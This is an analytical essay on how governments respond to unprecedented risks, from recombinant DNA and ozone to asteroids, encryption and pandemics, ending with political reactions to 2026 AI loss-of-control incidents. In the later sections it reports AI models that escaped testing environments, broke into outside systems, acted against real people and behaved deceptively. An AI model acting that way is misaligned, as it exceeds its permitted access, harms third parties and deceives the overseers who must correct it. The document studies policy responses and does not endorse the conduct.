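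This law required officials to consider several disasters without precedent, and they did, which is evidence that governments can think about what they have never seen. But the law asks for an assessment only once every ten years, and the strategy it requires is mostly about keeping civilians alive after a catastrophe. The law doesn't oblige anyone to prevent one. Planning for the aftermath makes sense for an asteroid or a supervolcano, but it is much less useful against a loss of control over AI that people can't reverse.

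The division of work between agencies matters too. If doctors report a strange case of anthrax, the CDC is clearly responsible for responding, and it has had plans for doing so since 1998. It is less clear who should receive a report that an AI model has deceived its developer. Britain's AI Security Institute studies loss of control, among other dangers, but it isn't responsible for dealing with incidents the way the CDC is.

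A department can also openly weigh the danger and accept it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) An officer who follows this strategy will put speed first, even if the officer personally puts the chance of losing control at 33%. The strategy may be mistaken, but the Pentagon had plainly considered the risk.

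Finally, officials may have no rule for what to do when they see a warning sign. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents' written comments were clear that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a sign of lost control, though they don't say how many respondents made the point. The claim is slightly too broad, since California already requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days. But reporting is only part of a mechanism, and no rule specifies which findings should lead the state to order a company to stop.

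Such a rule would be hard to write because officials disagree about what to look for. In the IST survey, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AI reached human-level ability, and 39% were sceptical. Without an agreed threshold, officials have to argue about whether each new incident is serious, and a worried official has no procedure to invoke.

Psychology may still have shaped some of these procedures. People often designed the forms and agencies soon after a disaster, and planned for the kind of event they had just lived through. The memory of the 2001 anthrax letters has faded, but the biodefence programmes that grew after them still have staff and budgets. Officials who never think about those attacks can therefore keep prioritising the dangers that frightened their predecessors.

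## When have governments acted before the first disaster?

Governments have sometimes acted against a danger before anyone could show that it had done harm. In the 1970s the United States set rules for genetic engineering and banned most spray cans that used ozone-destroying gases. It later paid astronomers to search for dangerous asteroids, and it is now replacing encryption that a future computer could break. If officials act only on dangers they can picture, dread, blame on somebody and reduce within their term, most of those conditions should have been present in each of these cases.

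### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, combined DNA from a virus that infects bacteria with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. The obvious next step was to put such DNA into *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might conceivably spread cancer. When Berg lectured in Sicily in the summer of 1971, about 80 people debated the hazards over beer until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

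*A Controversy On Tape* recounts that scientists at a 1973 conference decided to take their concerns about recombinant DNA to the public. Nobody had fallen ill, and the likelihood that anyone would was unknown. The biologist David Baltimore recalled in a talk for NIH (2022) that the National Academy of Sciences was slow to respond, so Paul Berg telephoned a few colleagues and formed a committee himself, which wrote its statement in a day.

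The statement appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 and asked researchers to voluntarily pause two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked, and the second as linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The pause lasted seven months, until about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that research could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, a principle that *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* sets out. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of US biomedical research, issued guidelines that its grant holders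 had to follow.

People could already imagine frightening outcomes. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes dystopian ideas of genetic engineering as already so widespread that a medical magazine assured its readers in 1973 that this was not *Brave New World*. A cancer epidemic was also a dreadful prospect, and the scientists knew that everyone would know whom to blame for it, even though nobody would have intended it.

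The pause placed little burden on the government, since it mainly affected the scientists, whose experiments were delayed. The scientists had reason to accept it, because outsiders might have imposed stricter limits. In summer 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes the public outcry and threats of regulation that followed Berg's warning, and his reluctance to say whether he regretted giving it.

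The Asilomar case is weaker evidence about officials than its fame suggests. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organized the meeting. Officials then adopted a solution that the experts had largely written. NIH could also enforce it unusually easily by withholding grants, but its guidelines did not bind private companies, a gap that the 2026 rules on synthetic DNA share.

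NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as experiments turned up no harm. The precautions may have prevented an accident, or there may have been little danger to begin with.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

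Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland warned at a press conference that losing 10% of it could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases a year in the United States, and they called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans.

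Manufacturers rejected the theory that CFCs would thin the ozone layer, but the National Academy of Sciences supported it in 1976, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol*. On 17 March 1978, three American agencies announced a ban on nonessential uses of CFCs in aerosols, according to EBSCO. Canada, Norway and Sweden passed bans at about the same time. Western Oregon University's *International Agreements on CFC Usage* notes that no measurements yet showed the ozone layer thinning, so these governments acted on a prediction.

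The ban cost little because hairspray and deodorant makers could use other propellants, and some were already switching. Aerosols accounted for about half of the world's CFCs in 1974. The 1978 ban did not cover refrigerators, foams or solvents, where CFCs would have been harder to replace.

Governments agreed to costly cuts in CFCs only after a shock. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone levels over Antarctica had fallen drastically, a loss soon known as the ozone hole. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits both this discovery and the original theory with prompting the international response. The dates support that account. In March 1985, two months before the scientists published their finding, countries signed a convention that committed them to little more than research and cooperation. In September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich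 countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

The ozone hole was still a warning, though, because it hadn't caused a wave of skin cancer. When negotiators signed the treaty, scientists had not finished establishing that CFCs caused the hole, and some members of the Reagan administration remained unconvinced. Eileen Claussen, then an official at the Environmental Protection Agency, told Scientific American in *The Ozone Hole Showed Humans Could Damage Earth* that her staff had to calculate what it would cost for everyone to wear hats and sunglasses instead.

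Industry support helped secure the treaty. DuPont, which made a quarter of the world's CFCs, first resisted regulation and then backed the treaty. The Rapid Transition Alliance attributes this change partly to the prospect of selling substitutes in Europe, which DuPont was better prepared to do because the American aerosol ban had spurred innovation.

People dreaded skin cancer and could easily picture it. Reagan had skin cancers removed from his nose in 1985 and 1987, which may or may not have influenced his support for the treaty. People could also blame the CFC manufacturers, although the manufacturers had not meant to harm anyone. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so almost none of the benefit would come during an official's term.

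### Asteroids

No large asteroid has struck a city in recorded history, but the geological record clearly shows that large asteroids hit the Earth. Congress first asked NASA to study the danger in 1991, at the urging of George Brown, a California Democrat who chaired the House science committee and was one of the few members with a physics degree. The Space Review dates significant policy interest in defending against asteroids from July 1994, when astronomers watched the fragments of a comet crash into Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as large as the Earth. The collision showed officials what an impact looked like without endangering anyone on Earth.

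In May 1998, two weeks after the comet film *Deep Impact* opened, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the goal of cataloguing 90% of nearby objects more than a kilometre wide within a decade. NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* lists the testimony. Astronomers reached that goal by about 2011. Campaigners had already asked for more in *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003), citing the Jupiter impact. They put its energy at a billion megatons of TNT, far above the usual estimates of several million megatons for the largest fragment.

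In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The legislators did have a precedent in mind, the extinction of the dinosaurs, which opens their findings in the U.S. Code's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey*.

They were less willing to pay for the search. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that the administration had not requested new funds for it and Congress had not provided any. The survey was still incomplete in 2021, according to AFPC's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission*. Legislators can therefore recognize a danger in law and still give it low priority in the budget.

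NASA's yearly spending on this work eventually rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014. Part of that increase came after a small asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people. In September 2022, in a test that cost about $325 million, NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small moon of another asteroid. The crash shortened the moon's orbit, which had taken just under 12 hours, by about half an hour, so engineers now know they can push an asteroid off course if they find it early enough.

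An object 140 metres wide hits the Earth about once in 20,000 years, so the chance of an impact during a four-year presidential term is 4/20,000, or 0.02%. Presidents therefore had little reason to act, especially since an impact would be nobody's fault. But the $40 million for 2014 was only about 0.2% of NASA's budget, and astronomers wanted the telescopes anyway.

Astronomers also agree on how to measure the danger. They can use craters to estimate how often impacts happen, and they can calculate where a particular asteroid is going. In early 2025, they estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Within weeks, further observations reduced the estimate to almost zero.

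### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Much of the internet relies on public-key encryption, which lets two computers communicate secretly without already sharing a secret key. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time, such as finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large quantum computer, which would calculate using the physics of very small particles, could solve these problems efficiently, although nobody had built one yet.

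Twenty-two years later, Chen, Jordan and colleagues (2016) set out the standards agency NIST's plan in *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography*. They acknowledged that experts disagreed about when such a computer would exist, though some predicted one within about 20 years. Because the current system had taken almost 20 years to deploy, Chen and colleagues argued that the government had to start preparing whether or not anyone could predict when the threat would arrive.

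The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the reasoning as an inequality. A government is already late if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until the computer exists

Spies can copy encrypted files today and read them once they have a quantum computer that can break the encryption. OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) gives this as the reason to begin replacing encryption before anyone knows of such a machine. Suppose an agency has files that must stay secret for 10 years, and it needs 15 years to replace its encryption. If it expects the computer in 20 years, it should have started five years ago.

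In December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to propose replacements. They submitted 82, and NIST and outside experts spent years trying to break them. NIST (2024) released the first three finished standards on 13 August 2024. The Office of the National Cyber Director projected that moving the government's priority systems to the new cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, excluding military and intelligence systems, according to OMB, the White House budget office. In November 2024, GAO still described the national strategy as "emerging". In June 2026 President Trump set firmer deadlines. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) requires agencies to protect the keys of their most important systems by the end of 2030 and their digital signatures by the end of 2031.

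Then AI systems began to find weaknesses. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. Two days later the NSA and two other agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, distinguishes the two events because Anthropic's published work doesn't threaten encryption in use and the agencies haven't said what the private discoveries were. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards and told organizations to adopt them faster.

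The agencies reported no attack that had used the discoveries. They acted on what AI companies had told them, and could do so within days because NIST had spent ten years preparing the replacement. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's advice built on a rule that already required quantum-resistant encryption in new national security purchases from 1 January. Large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supported the call, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

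Dread did little to drive this policy. Few voters worry about encryption, and the decade of preparation took place mostly out of public view. But officials did have a familiar enemy. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. The danger was also unprecedented only in a narrow sense. No quantum computer had broken the internet's encryption, but governments have been breaking one another's codes for centuries, and codebreaking is part of the NSA's job.

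Acting too fast is also risky. Soghoian worries that a rushed replacement could cost far more than a planned one and disable important systems.

### Pandemic preparedness before 2020

Governments also foresaw a pandemic, but they had far more precedent to draw on than in any of the cases above. Influenza pandemics had struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. In the summer of 2005, while bird flu was spreading in Asia, President George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. That November he asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, and Congress provided about $6.1 billion over the following months.

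But preparation requires money every year, and funding declined. During the 2009 pandemic, the government distributed about 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile and never fully replaced them. Federal grants to prepare hospitals for emergencies fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million in 2019.

Officials were still aware of the danger of a pandemic in 2019. That year the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. Participants couldn't agree on who was in charge, and they ran short of equipment. In September, about three months before Covid-19 appeared, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people.

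Before Covid-19, Britain ranked pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register, and a 2016 exercise showed that its hospitals and care homes would not cope. The official inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Like the American officials who expected a cyber Pearl Harbor, British planners focused too narrowly on the version of the danger they knew best.

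Ministers and presidents therefore believed in the risk and, at least in Britain, formally ranked it first, but did too little about it. A lack of precedent can't explain this. The most recent precedent, the 2009 pandemic, may even have reassured them, because it was mild and critics accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating it. South Korea had a more frightening experience in 2015, when an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people. Its government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 South Korea tested people much faster than the United States did.

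Electoral incentives are a better explanation, but only a partial one. Four influenza pandemics in about a century imply a chance of roughly 4% a year, or 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15% in a four-year term, so most presidents could expect to leave office before the next one. But 15% is about 750 times the chance of a large asteroid impact in the same term. One reason governments did relatively well on asteroids may be that astronomers only have to find each one once. Pandemic preparation needs funding every year, because masks expire and nurses need retraining.

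### What the cases have in common

| Case | Recall or picture | Dread | Culprit | Benefit within the term | Cheap fix | Experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Fiction | Yes | Scientists, but no intent | Possibly | Yes | Mostly, on a pause |
| Ozone | Skin cancer; ozone hole from 1985 | Yes | Manufacturers, but no intent | No | Yes for aerosols | Mostly, from 1976 |
| Asteroids | Jupiter, dinosaurs, films | Yes | None | Almost never | Yes | Yes |
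| Encryption | Older codebreaking | Little | Foreign spies | Partly | Moderately | On the mathematics, not the date |
| Pandemics before 2020 | Four influenza pandemics | Yes | None | 15% chance per term | No | Yes |

Other people could reasonably fill in some of these cells differently. The entries in the second column are especially generous, because a matching film or analogy is easy to find in hindsight.

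Governments can act without a previous disaster of the same kind. They also don't need a culprit who intends harm, since only the encryption case had one, or a benefit that arrives during their term in office, since that was missing or doubtful in all four successes. People dreaded the risk in three of the four, but they also dreaded pandemics, which governments neglected, so dread doesn't distinguish the risks governments act on from those they neglect.

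Practical conditions seem to matter more. The first steps were cheap for the government in the recombinant DNA, ozone and asteroid cases. They cost more for encryption, but there officials could point to foreign spies. Officials could also rely on Shor's proof, the orbit of an asteroid or, by 1985, a measured loss of ozone, rather than on opinion alone. Recombinant DNA is the exception, because nobody could measure that risk in 1974. Of the four cases, it most resembles loss of control over AI, where experts also disagree about the odds and the people issuing the warnings often do the work themselves. But Berg's colleagues were giving up a few months of experiments, while an AI company that paused might lose its market to a competitor.

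A low cost can't be enough to ensure action, because NASA's survey was cheap and still missed its deadline. We also can't tell from these cases how much a low cost helps. They are famous because governments acted, and they don't show how many similar warnings led to no action. Suppose experts warn of 100 dangers, 80 with cheap fixes and 20 with expensive ones, and governments act on 8 of the first group and 2 of the second. Cheap fixes would make up 80% of the successes, even though governments acted on 10% of each group and the price made no difference.

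One neglected danger can't correct for this, particularly one chosen because it later killed millions of people. People tend to forget the warnings that governments ignored and that turned out to be wrong. A fairer test would start with a complete set of serious warnings, such as all those the National Academy of Sciences issued between 1970 and 2000. Researchers would record how familiar, frightening and expensive to prevent each danger seemed at the time before looking up what the government did.

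## Did the AI incidents and warnings of 2026 change what officials did?

For decades, officials who worried about losing control of AI had no real case to point to. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had gone beyond the limits of a test and acted on real systems. People who worked for the companies also warned publicly that far worse could follow. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, but they allow a rough test of how officials respond once a danger has some small precedents.

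### How events and warnings reach the political agenda

A focusing event is a sudden, visible, harmful event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that such an event rarely changes policy by itself. Somebody must already have a workable proposal, and the people in power must be willing to adopt it. When these conditions coincide, a "policy window" opens briefly.

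Thomas Birkland made the idea easier to test in *After Disaster* (1997), which compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He defined focusing events as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn about at about the same time. Birkland found that these events did more to change policy when organized groups were ready to use them.

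The AI incidents meet most of this definition, but resignations and open letters don't, because they are only warnings. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explained how a warning can spread anyway. In an availability cascade, public talk about a risk makes it seem more likely, which produces more talk. Some people join in because they know little about the risk and reasonably assume that others know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet to protect their reputations. Kuran and Sunstein called people who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", whether their motives are selfish or generous.

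Their longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 a chemical company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of waste, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the school board for $1. The canal overflowed in 1976. Government tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in early 1978 that these levels were not threatening.

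That June, a resident named Lois Gibbs read frightening stories in the local newspaper and began going door to door to organize protests. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to pay for 239 families to move. In May 1980 the New York Times put a study of residents' chromosomes on its front page before other scientists had reviewed the study, which they later rejected as flawed. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion over five years for cleaning up waste dumps.

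Kuran and Sunstein thought the alarm over Love Canal went far beyond the evidence, because later studies found no unusual illness among residents. A 2008 follow-up by the state health department did report somewhat more birth defects than expected, so the case may be a poorer example of a false alarm than it seemed in 1999. Love Canal also fits Kingdon's account, since the EPA was already drafting a law on waste dumps before the publicity began.

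### What each mechanism predicts for 2026

These theories are older than the AI incidents, but anyone who applies them now already knows what happened, so it helps to state what evidence would count against each one.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Officials' attention jumps after the incidents, then fades | No jump, or years of attention with nothing new to remember |
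| Culprit | Officials get angry at the companies involved and try to restrict or punish them | Officials treat the incidents as malfunctions that were nobody's fault |
| Short time horizon | Officials make statements but put off anything costly until after the election on 3 November | Congress passes a costly measure before the election |

A cascade could last longer than we would expect from recall alone. In 1987, seven years after the Superfund law, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among the country's environmental problems.

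The prediction about postponement is the easiest to satisfy. Only a few per cent of bills introduced in Congress become law, so nearly any theory would have predicted that most AI bills would stall.

### Three months of incidents and warnings

On 22 July, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had left a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

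At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. Britain's AI Security Institute then reported its own incident in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which describes AI agents that went beyond what their task allowed and took sustained action against real people. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that they had also behaved deceptively.

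Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months there and gave up his shares in the company. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger called Coxon "correct", and Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years.

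That week, Anthropic announced a fourth incident, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they agreed.

### What Congress did before the election

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action in the three days after Coxon's resignation. According to *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff and included members who seldom took part in debates about AI.

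Their proposals varied widely. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill, written with a Republican, that would require developers to build in a "kill switch". Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a select committee on AI. On 14 September, in a week of alarm about rogue AI, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted it to cover the testing of frontier AI and Chinese access to advanced chips, as well as the misuse of AI in cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

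The leaders who controlled the timetable, however, showed little apparent urgency, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). The House had four working days left before the election. Its speaker, Mike Johnson, told CNN that rushing to regulate AI in an emergency session would lose the race to China. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to an AFP report carried by eNCA, *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

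A serious Senate bill seemed close for about a week. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan, 2026).

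By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason. The bill hasn't become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

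### What the White House asked of the companies

The Trump administration responded faster than Congress, but only with voluntary measures. On 4 August, less than two weeks after the news about OpenAI, officials met AI companies to discuss how the government might review new models before release. They had no plans to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

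At the end of September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls to stop models from hacking, outside audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called these promises "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

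In early December the administration's AI task force added deadlines. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its first board review. The companies still face no legal penalty for ignoring the deadlines, and the auditors have no set date for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

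### Britain, Europe and China

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had asked for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter.

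The European Union gained the power to enforce its AI rules in August 2026, in the middle of the incidents, but legislators had chosen that date in 2024.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, asked three Chinese AI companies to join American ones in slowing down. None had replied by his deadline of 22 September. The next day, a congressional hearing examined whether the United States and China could reach a binding agreement on catastrophic AI risks. Khanna then wrote to the companies again, asking among other things whether they were developing kill switches, according to Prokerala's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). He also asked American intelligence agencies to assess whether the country could respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system, a request that was more specific about loss of control than Schumer's.

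### What was binding by early December

After the election, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January, members produced more detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the Senate draft from September, none would override stronger state laws.

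- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

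The table sorts the main responses by what they required of anyone in early December.

| Type | Examples | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Schumer's request for a briefing; Burnham's call and the proposed Manchester Compact | None |
| Voluntary measures | Government review of new models; the six companies' commitments | None that the government can enforce |
| Bills and drafts | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act; kill switch bill; MONITOR; FRONTIER; SAFE | None unless they pass |
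| Laws that already covered loss of control | California's SB 53; the EU's AI Act | Duties on developers, set before the incidents |

Neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law on loss of control since the incidents began. The new federal rules on synthetic DNA were binding, but they were about misuse, and officials had begun revising them in 2025. So the incidents drew much more attention to loss of control but did not lead to binding federal action on it.

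### Did attention jump and then fade?

Attention to AI risks jumped after the incidents and warnings of 2026, as expected if people judge risks by how easily they recall examples. The jump also fits Slovic's observation that a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can cause great alarm. Unlike Three Mile Island, however, the AI incidents have not so far led to strict regulation.

The attention had not faded by early December. If anything, politicians had moved from general statements to detailed bills. But three months is too short to judge, and officials never had a quiet period to forget because more incidents, resignations and warnings kept coming.

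Recalling an incident may also have mattered less for officials who already expected trouble. In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, conducted before the most serious incidents, national security practitioners gave a median estimate of a one in three chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. An incident could make such people more willing to act without changing what they believed. The share of Americans who thought AI was advancing too fast was almost the same in February and September.

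AI systems also became much more capable during 2026. That alone might have made officials pay more attention, and it also made the incidents more likely. The effect of the incidents is hard to separate from the effect of greater capability, because we can't observe a 2026 in which the models improved but stayed inside their test environments.

### Did officials blame the companies?

The companies attracted blame. In August, Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. In a class-action lawsuit that followed, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its models acted autonomously. The SAFE draft would write a similar principle into federal law.

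But politicians directed much of their anger at each other. Schumer accused the Trump administration of ignoring the problem. Representative Joe Morelle said Republicans should be ashamed of doing nothing for four years. Johnson wanted Congress to meet with the companies' executives. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" about ten weeks after one of them admitted that its models had hacked another company.

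Trump's remarks after the September meeting come closest to the pattern the culprit theory describes. He said he believed people would use frontier models for good, and that when they didn't, "we are going to nab them". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do it. The meeting took place largely because models had acted without anyone telling them to, but the president talked about catching people. This is only one example, though, and Trump may simply have preferred a topic on which his government looked strong.

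The prediction about culprits therefore held in part. People blamed named companies, but the officials with the most power treated those companies as partners. One reason may be that the companies had disclosed the incidents themselves and were asking for rules, which made them harder to campaign against. OpenAI, for example, called for mandatory national safety requirements the day after Coxon resigned.

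### Did officials wait until after the election?

Congress passed nothing on loss of control before 3 November, and many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027. They were in the minority and couldn't schedule a vote, so they may have been waiting for a majority rather than putting off a hard decision because of short time horizons.

Johnson's behaviour is better evidence, because he did control the House timetable. He planned to use some of the four remaining days for a bill on data centres, whose effects voters could already see, but had no plans for a broader bill on AI. This is consistent with a politician who looks no further than the next election, but also with his own explanation that regulation would help China. The data centre bill may also have been ready when the others were not. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump's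 opposition and the lack of consensus as obstacles in mid-September, and both would have existed even without an election.

Elections can prompt quick action instead of delay. At Love Canal, a close race gave the governor a reason to act quickly, because he could move specific families out of their homes within weeks. A senator who voted for AI safety standards in September 2026 would have had no comparable result to show voters by November.

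Britain is a rough comparison, because it had no general election that autumn. Burnham's call still came almost three months after Coxon's resignation, and he put off a bill in favour of an international agreement, so an approaching election can't be the only reason governments delayed.

The new American bills also include long delays. Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would begin after 18 months. If the bill became law in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, so the delay could be practical, political or both.

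Industry support also had less effect than the earlier cases of synthetic DNA and ozone might suggest. The leaders of several large AI companies had backed a slowdown by mid-September, and Representative Greg Landsman said that everyone, including the industry, wanted regulation. Congress still didn't act. It is harder to agree on specific rules than on the need for rules, and the president opposed regulation.

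### Was it the incidents or the insiders' words?

The White House and Congress seem to have responded to different things. The White House met the companies five weeks before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have prompted that meeting. Most members of Congress spoke up only after he resigned, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

The summer recess doesn't explain why Congress took so long, because the House was also out of session in the week that Coxon resigned, and members could post on X from anywhere. But some members had already been working on the problem. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, told Reuters in late July that he had been writing AI legislation "for quite a while". On the day Coxon resigned, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described efforts already under way in the United States and Britain to ban the technology. As at Love Canal,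 the publicity reached people who were already working on proposals.

A single resignation is weak evidence about the danger. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and one in 1,000 would quit each year with a warning of extinction even if its technology were harmless. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Officials should therefore expect one whether or not the danger is real. By this measure, the 1,100 signatures on the July letter were stronger evidence, as was the agreement of colleagues who had kept their jobs.

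But Coxon's message was much easier to react to than the letter. He described a single terrible outcome, gave a date within the decade and accused two companies by name. The letter was a request for tools to manage the pace of research. Coxon had also given up money to speak, which made it harder to dismiss him as someone promoting his employer's product.

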